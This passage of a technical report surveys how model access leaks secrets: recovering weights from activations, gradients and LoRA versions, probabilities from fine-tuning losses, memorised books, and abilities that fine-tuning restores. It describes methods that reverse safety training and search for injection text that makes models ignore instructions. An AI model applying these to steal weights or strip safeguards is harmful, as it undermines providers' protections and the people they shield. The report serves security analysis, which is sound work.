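Most of a transformer's weights are in matrices that multiply a vector. Suppose one such matrix *W* turns an input *x* into *y* = *Wx*, and a user can read both vectors at every position in a text. If *W* is 2 × 2, the first position might have *x* = (1, 1) and *y* = (3, 3), and the second *x* = (1, 2) and *y* = (4, 6). If the first row of *W* is (*a*, *b*), then *a* + *b* = 3 and *a* + 2*b* = 4, so the row is (2, 1). The same calculation gives (0, 3) for the second row.

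For a larger matrix, the user places the inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix *X* and the outputs as the columns of *Y*. Then *Y* = *WX*, and the least-squares solution is

*W* = *YX*ᵀ(*XX*ᵀ)⁻¹

Each position supplies one equation for every row of *W*, so the number of positions needed equals the length of *x*, however many rows the matrix has. A layer with 4,096 inputs needs 4,096 independent positions, or 4,097 if the layer also adds a constant vector. A text of about 3,000 English words could supply them. To recover a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the user reads about 34 million numbers, only twice as many as the matrix contains.

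This result is derived mathematically rather than measured in an experiment, and real activations complicate it. Services round the values they store, so a user would collect extra positions to average out the errors. Activations also vary very little across inputs in some directions, and the estimate of *W* will be poor there. A copy with such errors should behave well on ordinary text but might differ from the original on unusual text. With fewer than 4,096 positions, the user learns how the layer treats combinations of the inputs already seen, but nothing about directions perpendicular to all of them.

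Feed-forward layers take somewhat more data to recover because they widen the vector before narrowing it again. In GPT-2 Small, the second feed-forward matrix has 3,072 inputs, four times the model's width of 768. A user who could read the values on both sides of every matrix would in effect have the weights after processing no more text than a short report contains.

### Combining logits with hidden states

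Logits alone reveal the output projection *W* only up to an unknown change of coordinates. Someone who also has the final hidden states can solve for *W* exactly, using the same algebra as for any other linear layer. The hidden states don't reveal *W* at all without the logits, because the model computes them before it applies *W*.

In the toy model with four tokens, prompts A and B have hidden states (1, 2) and (3, 1), and the fourth token's logits are 0 and 5. The fourth row of *W* must satisfy *a* + 2*b* = 0 and 3*a* + *b* = 5, so it is (2, −1). The user can find the other rows the same way. If the service returns log-probabilities instead of logits, the user recovers each row minus a vector that is the same for every row, and subtracting this vector doesn't change the probabilities.

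Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, tested this calculation on text classifiers. Each classifier consisted of BERT, a public model that converts text into vectors, followed by a private linear layer that scored the possible classes. The attacker submitted a text to the classifier and received each class's log-probability. The attacker could run the same text through a public copy of BERT to get the hidden state, which the classifier had not returned.

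When the business had left BERT's weights unchanged, 769 queries were enough to copy a classifier that judged whether sentences were positive or negative. The copy gave the same answer as the original on every test sentence. BERT-base's vectors have 768 entries, so the derivation predicts exactly 769 queries for a layer with an added constant. A second task with three classes took twice as many queries as the vector length. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues explained that they collected more equations than the minimum because rounding can make the smallest set unstable.

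The attack worked with ordinary sentences as inputs, so it is hard to distinguish from normal use of the service. Carlini and colleagues later acknowledged that their recovery of the output projection closely resembles this method. Unlike this attacker, they had no public copy of the earlier layers to supply the hidden states.

### When only the states between blocks are visible

An activation interface may return only the hidden states that pass from one layer to the next. The difference between two successive states is then the combined contribution of the layer's attention and feed-forward parts. The user can't see the values inside either part, so the equations for the weights are no longer linear.

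Counting the unknowns gives a lower limit on the data required. In a standard design, the attention part has four *d* × *d* matrices, where *d* is the width, and the feed-forward part has two matrices with 4*d*² entries each. That makes about 12*d*² unknown weights. Each position supplies *d* numbers, so the user needs at least 12*d* positions, or about 49,000 for a width of 4,096. That is a small amount of text, but having enough equations doesn't give the user a way to solve them. The user could train a replacement block to reproduce the observed outputs, which would copy the original block's behaviour on similar text but not necessarily recover its weights.

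Recent theory shows that attention, at least in isolation, is easier to recover than its nonlinearity suggests. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied a single attention head, one of several units that work in parallel to mix information between positions. Their learner can submit any sequence of vectors and receives one number for each sequence. The head has a matrix *W*, which determines how much attention each position receives, and a vector *v*, which determines what each position contributes to the output.

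Their method can be illustrated with tokens that are single numbers. Suppose that *W* = 0.5 and *v* = 2.

1. The learner submits the one-token sequence 1. With nothing else to attend to, the head returns 1 × 2 = 2, which reveals *v*.
2. The learner submits the sequence 2, 1. The two tokens contribute 4 and 2, and the head returns a weighted average of about 3.245. The first token must therefore have received 62 percent of the attention.
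3. For two tokens, the softmax is a simple S-shaped curve that the learner can invert. A share of 62 percent corresponds to a score difference of 0.5, which equals *W*.

In *d* dimensions, each two-token query gives one linear equation, and *d* + *d*² queries recover everything. For a width of 4,096 this is about 17 million queries. A head's *W* usually has low rank, which reduces the number. Bhattamishra and colleagues pointed out that the equivalent problem is considerably harder for a small feed-forward network.

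Several heads together cause a new difficulty, because the learner sees only the sum of their outputs. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that the parameters are then not uniquely determined in general. For example, if two heads have the same *W*, only the sum of their *v* vectors affects the output. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, showed that this ambiguity does not prevent someone from recovering a version that behaves identically. Their algorithm merges heads that share a *W*, and separates the others by repeating a token. As the number *m* of copies grows, head *h* contributes a term of the form

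*c*ₕ*r*ₕ / (*m* + *r*ₕ)

where *c*ₕ and *r*ₕ depend on that head's parameters. With *H* heads, outputs for 2*H* values of *m* are enough to identify all the terms. Further queries show which terms in different experiments belong to the same head.

The full algorithm takes 4*Hd*² − 2*H* + 1 queries, or about 2.1 billion for 32 heads and a width of 4,096. A user who received a whole vector from each query instead of one number would probably need far fewer. Precision is a more serious obstacle, because the guarantee assumes exact outputs. Small errors in the outputs cause proportional errors in the recovered weights, but the constant of proportionality can be arbitrarily large if two heads are nearly alike.

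Both papers assume that the learner can submit arbitrary vectors. An ordinary customer can submit only tokens, but a researcher who may overwrite hidden states as well as read them can do something close to this. Letting researchers modify internals could therefore help them learn much more from inspecting them, even though modification seems less revealing than inspection. Neither result covers a complete block from a production model. Kim and Kim came closest, studying a single-layer transformer with a simplified feed-forward part and no added constants.

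### What gradients expose

A gradient with respect to either the weights or the input can expose the other. The simplest case is an output *y* = *wx*, where the weight *w*, the input *x* and the output are all single numbers. The gradient of *y* with respect to *w* is *x*, and its gradient with respect to *x* is *w*.

Training uses gradients with respect to weights. For a linear layer *y* = *Wx* + *b*, let *δ* be the gradient of the model's error with respect to *y*. The gradient with respect to *W* is the outer product *δx*ᵀ, whose rows are all multiples of the input *x*. For example, if *x* = (3, 1, 2) and *δ* = (0.5, −1), the two rows are (1.5, 0.5, 1) and (−3, −1, −2). The gradient with respect to *b* is *δ*, so dividing the first row by 0.5 recovers *x* exactly. *R-CONV* (2024) uses this step to recover the input to the last layer of an image classifier, then works backward through the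 earlier layers to reconstruct the training image.

When a gradient is computed over several inputs, it is a sum of outer products, and each row is a weighted sum of the inputs. This makes individual inputs harder to recover but doesn't always hide them. *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably* (2022) gives a method for separating them in a two-layer network and tests it on two artificial inputs, using a network with 5,000 hidden neurons. The reconstruction error was small, but this test is much simpler than recovering a batch of documents from a language model's gradient.

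A researcher who requests gradients for their own text learns nothing new about that text. Input leakage matters when someone else supplied part of the input, as when hospitals train a model together and exchange gradients instead of patient records, or when a conversation includes a hidden system prompt. In a model with a separate table of input embeddings, only the rows for tokens in the input can have nonzero gradients. An interface that returned those gradients for a whole conversation would therefore reveal every distinct token in the hidden prompt, but not the order of the tokens.

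Tools that explain a model's decisions often use gradients with respect to inputs. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the pixels that most affected an image classifier's answer. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) showed that a company offering such explanations could reveal the model itself. For a linear model, a single gradient contains all the weights.

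Their main theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network computes

*f*(*x*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ max(*A*ᵢ · *x*, 0)

where *A*ᵢ holds the weights into neuron *i* and *w*ᵢ is the weight out of it. The gradient stays constant as the input changes, until a neuron switches on or off. At that point it changes by exactly *w*ᵢ*A*ᵢ. The attacker moves along a line through the space of inputs, uses binary search to locate each switch, and subtracts the gradients on either side. This gives each neuron's weights except for their sign, which the attacker then works out from the network's outputs.

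For a network with *h* hidden neurons whose weight vectors are linearly independent, the number of queries Milli and colleagues' method needs grows only as *h* log *h*, regardless of input size. With outputs alone, the method needs about *d* times as many queries, where *d* is the number of entries in the input.

They also trained copies of larger image classifiers to match both the outputs and the gradients of the originals. For a small convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits, the copy reached 95 percent accuracy after 10 gradient queries, but needed 1,000 queries when they returned only outputs. The advantage shrank to about tenfold for two deeper networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18. Many explanation tools smooth gradients by averaging them over noisy versions of the image, but this gave practically no protection against copying.

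In a language model, the gradient of a token's logit with respect to the final hidden state is that token's row of the output projection. A user who could request this gradient could recover the whole matrix, one row per query, without solving any equations. An interface that returns this gradient therefore reveals the final layer even if it returns neither logits nor hidden states.

### Why ReLU extraction has not reached production transformers

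An attacker who can't see gradients can estimate them by changing an input slightly and measuring how much the output changes. Researchers have used this idea to recover complete ReLU networks through queries alone. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) proves that the boundaries at which neurons switch can often reveal the architecture and all the weights, apart from reorderings and rescalings that don't affect the network's output. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) compares the problem to breaking a cipher by choosing messages and studying their encrypted forms. Unlike ciphers, which use exact arithmetic, neural networks round their values, so the attack has to work around small errors.

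The demonstrations of weight extraction that Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues cited in 2021 were on networks with at most two hidden layers. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) argues that the earlier methods failed on deeper networks because they were incomplete, and not just because depth increased the computation they needed. In deeper layers, they often collected too few independent equations to determine a neuron's weights, so they returned wrong answers. The paper provides a way to collect more independent equations and reports the first complete extraction in polynomial time, on much deeper networks than before.

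Research has since moved toward less informative interfaces and other model designs. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) and *Normal Alignment* (2026) both concern services that return only the predicted class. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) covers convolutional networks whose architecture the attacker doesn't know. Other groups have published methods for recurrent networks and for activation functions other than ReLU.

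In 2024, Carlini and colleagues gave five reasons why these methods did not carry over to production language models, and progress since then has been uneven.

| Obstacle in 2024 | Position by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inputs are tokens, so the attacker can't change them slightly | Remains for ordinary customers |
| Activation functions are often smooth, with no sharp switches to locate | Methods exist for some functions in other kinds of network |
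| Attention, normalisation and connections that skip layers | Theory covers attention in a single layer |
| Models are far larger than any network recovered so far | Remains |
| Services return outputs with limited precision | Remains, though some methods tolerate small errors |

The first obstacle is the most relevant to access decisions. A customer who submits tokens can't move an input slightly from "cat" toward "dog", so they can't measure the small changes that the method depends on. Someone who can submit vectors instead of tokens could measure them, and an interface that returned unrounded values would also weaken the precision obstacle. Developers should therefore be cautious about treating the failure of these methods against public APIs as evidence that a deeper research interface is safe.

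In August 2026, Kim and Kim reviewed earlier work on recovering parameters through queries. For production language models, the result they gave was still Carlini and colleagues' recovery of the width and the final layer.

### Models with public and private parts

Many businesses build products by adding a small private component to a public model, as in the BERT classifiers above. If the business has also fine-tuned the public model, a customer can only approximate the private component's inputs. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues measured the effect with BERT-base.

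| Task | Public part | Queries | Accuracy of the original | Agreement of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentence | Unchanged | 769 | 75% | 100% |
| Positive or negative sentence | Fine-tuned | 1,821 | 91% | 83% |
| Relation between two sentences | Unchanged | 1,536 | 43% | 100% |
| Relation between two sentences | Fine-tuned | 3,456 | 83% | 44% |

The classifiers that leaked completely also performed poorly. On the second task, the classifier was 43 percent accurate, while random guessing would be right about a third of the time, so it has little commercial value. Businesses therefore already have a reason to fine-tune the public part, and fine-tuning also makes the private layer harder to copy exactly.

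Fine-tuning doesn't prevent imitation. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues also tried a combined attack, which trains a copy of the whole classifier on the service's answers and then solves for the last layer using the copy's hidden states. With 39,270 queries, the copy of the BERT-base classifier for the second task agreed with the original 75 percent of the time, as did a copy made by imitation alone. Across 18 combinations of model and task, solving for the last layer usually helped, but by at most a few percentage points.

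*Gecko* (2026) presents an image classifier design that keeps a one-layer component private and makes the rest public. In one test, attackers submitted 6,400 images and trained copies on the probabilities the classifier returned. The original was 95.5 percent accurate. A copy that could adjust all its weights reached 85.7 percent, and one that kept the exact public part fixed reached 55.8 percent. Knowing the public part apparently didn't help this attacker, who trained a copy instead of solving equations. If the private layer is linear and the service returns precise probabilities, the earlier derivation implies that an attacker could recover the layer with one more query than the layer has inputs. The 55.8 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that the private layer is secure.

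Similar reasoning applies to a model divided between ordinary memory and a protected enclave, a part of a device whose memory the owner cannot read. The owner can see the vectors that pass in and out of the enclave and may be able to choose the ones that go in. If the enclave contains a single linear layer and the vectors are unmasked, the owner can solve for the layer's weights. If the enclave also contains the nonlinear steps, or the vectors are masked with random numbers, the owner can no longer find the weights by solving simple linear equations. The fraction of weights inside the enclave is a poor measure of protection, since a large linear layer can be easier to recover than a small nonlinear block.

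Another approach is to publish the weights in a disguised form. *Taylor Unswift* (2024) describes TaylorMLP, which replaces the weights of a language model's feed-forward layers with the terms of a Taylor series, a sum of powers that approximates the same calculation. Users can run the model without receiving the original weights. To test the protection, the researchers reset the hidden weights to random values and tried to restore them by fine-tuning on four question-answering datasets. Accuracy remained well below the original's, which is not surprising, since 1.05 billion of Mistral-7B's weights had to be relearned from fairly small datasets. The test did not cover a more capable attacker, who could run the disguised layers on millions of vectors and train replacements on the results.

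### Recovering a base model from its fine-tuned versions

A developer may publish several fine-tuned versions of a model but withhold the base model, perhaps because it lacks safety training. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) showed in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* that the base model's weights can be recovered from the published versions if the developer fine-tuned them with LoRA.

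LoRA fine-tunes a model by adding a matrix *M* of low rank *r* to a base matrix *W*, and the developer can choose to publish only the sum, *W* + *M*. One sum doesn't reveal *W*, because many different pairs of matrices add up to it. But all the fine-tuned versions share the same *W*, and each differs from it in only a few directions.

When the corrections have rank 1, subtracting version 2 from version 1 cancels *W* and leaves *M*₁ − *M*₂, whose columns lie in the plane formed by the two corrections' directions. Subtracting version 3 from version 1 gives another plane. The two planes normally meet in a single line, the direction of *M*₁. The same argument applied to the rows, along with the requirement that *M*₂ also have rank 1, fixes the rest of *M*₁, and subtracting it from version 1 gives *W*. So three versions are enough in principle if their corrections are sufficiently different and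 the published numbers are exact.

Horwitz and colleagues' method, Spectral DeTuning, uses more versions and improves its estimate in steps:

1. Average the published matrices to get a first estimate of *W*.
2. Subtract this estimate from each version, and keep only the *r* strongest directions of the difference as an estimate of its correction.
3. Subtract each estimated correction from its version and average the results to get a better estimate of *W*.
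4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops improving.

The method starts with a rank below *r* and raises it gradually, which makes the result more accurate. It needs no training data and never runs the model. The researchers tested it on an image classifier (ViT), the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the language model Mistral-7B. All three base models were public, so the researchers could check the results. The typical errors in the table are calculated from the average logarithm of the squared error in each layer.

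| Base model | Versions used | Typical difference between one version and the base | Typical error after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 5 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, trained on example conversations | 12 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, trained on human preferences | 8 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻¹² |

The recovered Mistral model produced nearly the same text as the model before preference training, so the attack in effect reversed that training. The attack took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics processors. The researchers took the Stable Diffusion versions from a public website where users share their own fine-tuned models. The attack also worked when the corrections differed in rank, from 8 to 100, although with a larger error.

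Horwitz and colleagues knew of no developer that had published several versions of a language model with LoRA-based safety training, so they presented the result as a warning about combining two common practices. The method doesn't apply to full fine-tuning, which can change a matrix in every direction. It also recovers only the starting weights that the versions share. If a developer safety-trains the whole model once and then publishes several LoRA versions of it, an attacker would recover the safety-trained model, not the original.

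In 2024 Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence. *LoREnc* (2026) proposes one that encrypts both the base model and its LoRA corrections with a low-rank key. It can protect only future releases, because a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. In tests against Spectral DeTuning, random keys and keys based only on the corrections failed, but a key that took account of the base model's structure kept the recovery error high even when the attacker had many versions. The defence added 0.2 percent to the number of parameters in Stable Diffusion's main network. The result covers only one attack, and an attacker who knows how the defence works might design a better one.

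## What fine-tuning access reveals

A customer of a fine-tuning service uploads examples, each containing a prompt and the reply the model should learn to give. The provider trains a copy of its model on these examples and keeps the resulting weights. The customer receives a record of the training error, called the loss, and can send prompts to the changed model. The loss can contain probabilities that the provider withholds elsewhere, and the changed model may produce text or show abilities that safety training had suppressed in the original. Someone who can read the activations of both models may also learn what the training examples were about. Publishing several fine-tuned versions of a model still looks riskier than offering this service, because outsiders can sometimes recover the base weights from them.

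### Probabilities in the training loss

During training, the model assigns a probability to each token of the example reply, given the prompt and the reply's earlier tokens. The usual loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities:

loss = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the reply and *p*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*th token. If the reply is a single token and the loss is 3.91, the token's probability is *e*^−3.91, or about 0.02. The customer chose that token, which might not have appeared in an ordinary list of the five most likely tokens.

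The loss for a longer reply is the average of its tokens' losses. Suppose the model gives the first of two tokens a probability of 0.5 and the second a probability of 0.02. Their losses are 0.69 and 3.91, and the average is 2.30. A customer who sees only the average can't tell which token was unlikely. If they also submit the first token alone and get 0.69, they can work out the second token's loss, since 2 × 2.30 − 0.69 = 3.91.

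These values describe the original model only if training has barely changed it by the time the service computes the loss. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights, so a customer who sets it close to zero gets the loss of a practically unchanged model. Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) found in *Fun-tuning* that Google's fine-tuning service for Gemini accepted learning rates as low as 10⁻⁴⁵ and returned the same losses at every rate they tested below about 10⁻¹³. The service also allowed a batch size of 1, which meant processing one example per step, so each reported loss belonged to a single example. It shuffled the examples, but always in the same way for a given number of examples.

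At the time, the Gemini API did not return log-probabilities, and Google had not documented how it calculated the loss. For comparison, Labunets and colleagues used Vertex AI, Google's service for businesses, which did report the average log-probability of a reply. They assumed that both services ran the same model. As they lengthened a reply, its training loss and its total negative log-probability rose together, and the difference between the two stayed nearly constant for each prompt. They proposed this formula:

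training loss = *K*(*X*) + total negative log-probability of the reply

The term *K*(*X*) depends only on the prompt *X*. Labunets and colleagues did not establish where it comes from, but it may arise because the service also counted errors in predicting the prompt.

Across ten open-ended questions, the training loss correlated almost perfectly with the log-probabilities for long replies. The correlation was weaker for short replies, because differences in *K* between prompts made up more of the total. To test whether short replies were still informative, the researchers took questions with brief, well-known answers, such as Scooby-Doo's breed (Great Dane). They made ten versions of each question by adding a random token to the end, and ranked the versions by training loss and by log-probability. The version with the lowest loss was usually near the top of the log-probability ranking, but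 not always first.

If the formula is exact, the unknown term is a smaller obstacle than these results suggest. Two replies to the same prompt share the same *K*, so subtracting one loss from the other leaves the difference between their log-probabilities. The rank argument that reveals a model's width requires only these differences. For a width of 4,096, a customer would need the losses of about 4,100 one-token replies to each of about 4,100 prompts, or roughly 17 million examples. This estimate comes from algebra, not an experiment, and assumes the service reports losses precisely enough. A provider would also probably notice a customer submitting that many examples.

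For smaller uses of the channel, Google did not charge for the fine-tuning jobs, but each took about 10 minutes for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 40 minutes for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Labunets and colleagues used the losses to guide a search for text that makes a model ignore its user's instructions. They noted that any automated method that needs a loss value could use the service in the same way.

They reported the problem to Google in November 2024, and in early April 2025 Google raised the minimum learning rate to 10⁻³ and the minimum batch size to 4. At the higher rate, training soon changes the model enough that later losses no longer describe the original. The larger batch combines several examples in each reported value. If four examples have losses of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the customer sees only their average of 3. These limits greatly reduce how much a customer can learn from each job, but they probably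 don't close the channel completely, because training normally computes the loss of the first batch before it changes any weights.

Labunets and colleagues also compared the settings that other services allowed in April 2025.

| Service | Lowest learning-rate setting | Smallest batch | Order of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini API | 10⁻³ (previously 10⁻⁴⁵) | 4 (previously 1) | Fixed |
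| Google, Vertex AI | 10⁻⁴⁵ (not rechecked in April) | Automatic | Fixed |
| OpenAI | 10⁻⁵ (previously 10⁻³¹) | 1 | Customer can control it |
| Anthropic models, through Amazon | 10⁻¹ | Automatic | Fixed |

The learning rates cannot be compared directly because some services multiply the customer's setting by a hidden rate. OpenAI introduced its minimum around January 2025, before Labunets and colleagues had reported anything to the company. They did not know why OpenAI introduced it.

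### Memorised training data

Language models memorise part of their training text, and safety training makes them less likely to recite it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) showed that memorised text could still be extracted from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT. The study disrupted the model's usual chat behaviour and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data for $200 in queries. The longest passage had over 4,000 characters.

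The researchers then took the 1,000 longest passages that the model had recited and prompted it with all but the last 50 tokens of each. It supplied those 50 tokens exactly only 3.5 percent of the time. When they gave the same prompts to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that was not trained for conversation and behaves more like a base model, it succeeded 75 percent of the time. An auditor who had tested only the chat model with such prompts would have concluded that it had memorised very little.

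Customers usually can't use the base model, but fine-tuning can make a chat model behave more like one. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) developed a fine-tuning method in addition to the earlier one, and used the two to recover thousands of training examples from proprietary models, including ChatGPT. One co-author later discussed the result in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), which shows pieces of *New York Times* articles that the group recovered from a fine-tuned ChatGPT. The articles came from OpenAI's original training, not from the examples the researchers uploaded. The paper also notes that fine-tuning had changed the model, so it was no longer the one the public used.

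More recent experiments have recovered much longer passages. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on an ordinary writing task, then looked for text from 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They generated 100 outputs for each book excerpt and measured coverage. Coverage is the share of a book's words that appeared in a matching run of at least five words in any output, not counting phrases already in the prompt.

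Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's average coverage was 7 percent, and its longest matching run was 26 words. After fine-tuning on work by other authors, the three models averaged 49 percent. Coverage of some books reached about 90 percent, and the longest runs exceeded 460 words.

The models reproduced most of this text in short fragments. About 77 percent of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and 5.6 percent were in runs of 50 or more, so long passages made up roughly 3 percent of the text. A few popular books were much more exposed. GPT-4o reproduced 69 percent of *Coraline* and 44 percent of *The Hunger Games* in runs of at least 50 words. Liu and colleagues also owned the books, so they could check which outputs matched. Someone without a copy would have 100 versions of each excerpt and could not be certain which sentences were genuine.

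Since the books were not in the fine-tuning data, the models must have memorised them earlier. As a control, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on machine-generated stories. The models then reproduced almost no long passages, so learning the writing task was not enough to explain the result. All three models tended to reproduce the same books. The correlation between their coverage scores was at least 0.90, which suggests that the companies had trained on much of the same material.

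Recovery is far less reliable for training data in general. *Retracing the Past* (2025) tested several methods on safety-trained Llama models and counted how often each produced an exact match of 50 tokens. A method designed to counteract safety training succeeded in about 1 to 1.4 percent of attempts, and a new method that included fine-tuning succeeded in 2.8 to 6.0 percent. When a few wrong tokens were allowed, the new method succeeded in 17 to 19 percent of attempts on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. These results don't conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, because these are rates per attempt, while Liu and colleagues combined many attempts on books that were probably common in the training data.

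### Abilities that safety training suppresses

Fine-tuning can also restore abilities that safety training had suppressed. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported early evidence that fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards. Fine-tuning on commonly used datasets with no harmful intent also weakened them, though to a lesser extent. Providers had designed their safeguards for people who prompt a finished model, and those safeguards did not cover customers who could change it.

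Liu and colleagues observed the suppression and its reversal in a single model family. Meta published both the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and the version trained to follow instructions, so the researchers could measure recitation at each stage. The base model reproduced a lot of text from the test books. Instruction training reduced this almost to chance level, and fine-tuning then brought most of it back.

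Recitation is a clearer test of whether an ability was already present than a general skill is, because a model can't learn the exact wording of a book from examples that don't contain it. If a model can solve a type of chemistry problem after fine-tuning but not before, safety training might have suppressed the skill, or the fine-tuning examples might have taught it. An evaluator could check by fine-tuning a model known to lack the skill on the same examples. If that model improves just as much, the examples probably taught the skill.

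The distinction matters less to a provider than to an evaluator, since the customer ends up with the ability either way. A provider offering a tier that includes fine-tuning should therefore not rely on how the model behaved before the customer changed it. If the provider has tested only the safety-trained version, it doesn't know what the model can do once customers fine-tune it.

### Traces of the training data in activations

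Fine-tuning can reveal information about the customer as well as the provider, for example when a company trains a model on confidential documents and then lets other people use it. *Pandora's White-Box* (2024) reported a method that could recover over half of the fine-tuning dataset from a fine-tuned model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone with access to activations can often identify the subject of the training data without recovering any of its text.

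The method runs the original and fine-tuned models on the same unrelated texts, subtracts one model's hidden states from the other's, and averages the differences.

| | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | (1.0, 0.2) | (1.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.1) |
| Text 2 | (−0.6, 0.9) | (−0.3, 0.8) | (0.3, −0.1) |
| Average | | | (0.3, 0.0) |

The average keeps the change that both texts share and cancels the rest. Minder and colleagues calculated it across 10,000 texts at each of the first five token positions, using the network's middle layer.

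They interpreted the resulting vectors in two ways. With Patchscope, they inserted a vector into the model while it processed a simple prompt and recorded which tokens the model then predicted. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". With steering, they added a multiple of the vector to the hidden states while the model wrote. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model trained on invented facts about baking produced something resembling a cake recipe. Steering also worked on a model that other researchers had trained only on sequences of numbers, chosen to give it a preference for cats. That model produced a joke about cats, although its training data never mentioned them.

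Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models made from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the Patchscope and steering results to an automated investigator built on GPT-5, which could also send prompts to both the original and fine-tuned models. A comparison investigator had only the models' ordinary replies. A second language model graded each investigator's description of the training from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the investigator had found the broad subject.

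| Information available | Prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary replies only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Activation access was therefore much more informative than extra prompts. It usually revealed the subject, but the investigator missed many details even with activation differences.

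The main objection is that these models were unusually easy to identify because their training was narrow. If every example concerns cake, a model can reduce its loss by shifting its hidden states toward cake whatever the input, and the method detects this constant shift. Minder and colleagues found evidence for this explanation. When they removed the shift from the fine-tuned models, the models predicted the fine-tuning data less well. Two of the three models tested also predicted unrelated text better, which suggests that the shift was a form of overfitting.

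Mixing in just one unrelated text for every ten training examples substantially weakened the traces. With equal amounts of each, the investigator's average grade no longer rose above 2. Mixing also made the models learn the intended facts less well, with the largest loss in Llama 3.2 1B. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no detectable trace. More realistic training for a particular field left partly detectable traces.

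So the 91 percent figure is a poor estimate of what someone could learn about a developer's general chat training. It is more relevant to a business that fine-tunes an open model on one product or one area of law and then publishes the weights, since anyone can compare the published model with the original. A business that wants to keep the subject private could mix in unrelated data, but would have to check that the model still learned what it was meant to learn.

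### What providers restrict and what researchers lose

Some providers use classifiers to reject training files that appear to contain harmful material. Labunets and colleagues noted that customers can disguise such material. Screening is also poorly suited to stopping leaks through the returned losses, because the training file may contain nothing harmful. Labunets and colleagues described their own fine-tuning jobs as indistinguishable from ordinary ones. The task that recovered memorised books would also be hard to screen out, since it resembles what a company might do to build a writing assistant.

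Output filters can still work after fine-tuning has weakened a model's safety training, because they are separate from the model's weights. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Google's filter lowered some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores, but the model's outputs still covered 85 percent of *Sapiens*.

Limits on training settings also inconvenience honest customers. The best learning rate depends partly on the size of the dataset, and small rates often make training more stable. Developers use loss values to see whether a model is learning and to decide when to stop. Safety researchers also need them when a fine-tuned model fails to show a dangerous ability, because the loss curve helps them tell whether the model lacks the ability or the training run didn't work.

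OpenAI is withdrawing its self-serve fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never used the service lost access on 7 May 2026. On 2 July the company closed it to organisations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027 and can use their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the underlying base models. OpenAI gives no reason for the change, so the withdrawal isn't evidence that the company was responding to leakage. Cost is another possible explanation, since Labunets and colleagues considered fine-tuning more expensive to host than text generation.

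Outside groups that had not already fine-tuned OpenAI's models can no longer use GPT-4o to repeat the experiments on memorised books. Auditors also lose one of the few ways to find out what safety training hides. In *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a blog post on the 2023 recovery of training data, the researchers warned that testing only the safety-trained model can hide vulnerabilities. At the time, they could compare ChatGPT with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but OpenAI scheduled that model to shut down on 28 September 2026.

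Researchers can still fine-tune models with published weights, and some of what they learn will probably apply to closed models. Liu and colleagues' DeepSeek results, for example, would have been a good guide to which books GPT-4o and Gemini had memorised. However, an open model is a poor substitute for a closed one when testing safeguards, because each company's safety training and output filters differ.

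## Leakage through reasoning records, shared caches and timing

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer show customers the full reasoning record a model writes before its answer, but their services have still sent customers the record in encrypted form. In July 2026, researchers found that a customer of any of the three could read the record by passing it to a weaker model from the same provider. The providers have since blocked this method. Other evidence suggests that a rival can copy much of a model's ability without seeing the record. Customers can also learn things from a service's response time, which no list of permissions includes.

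### Why customers hold text they can't read

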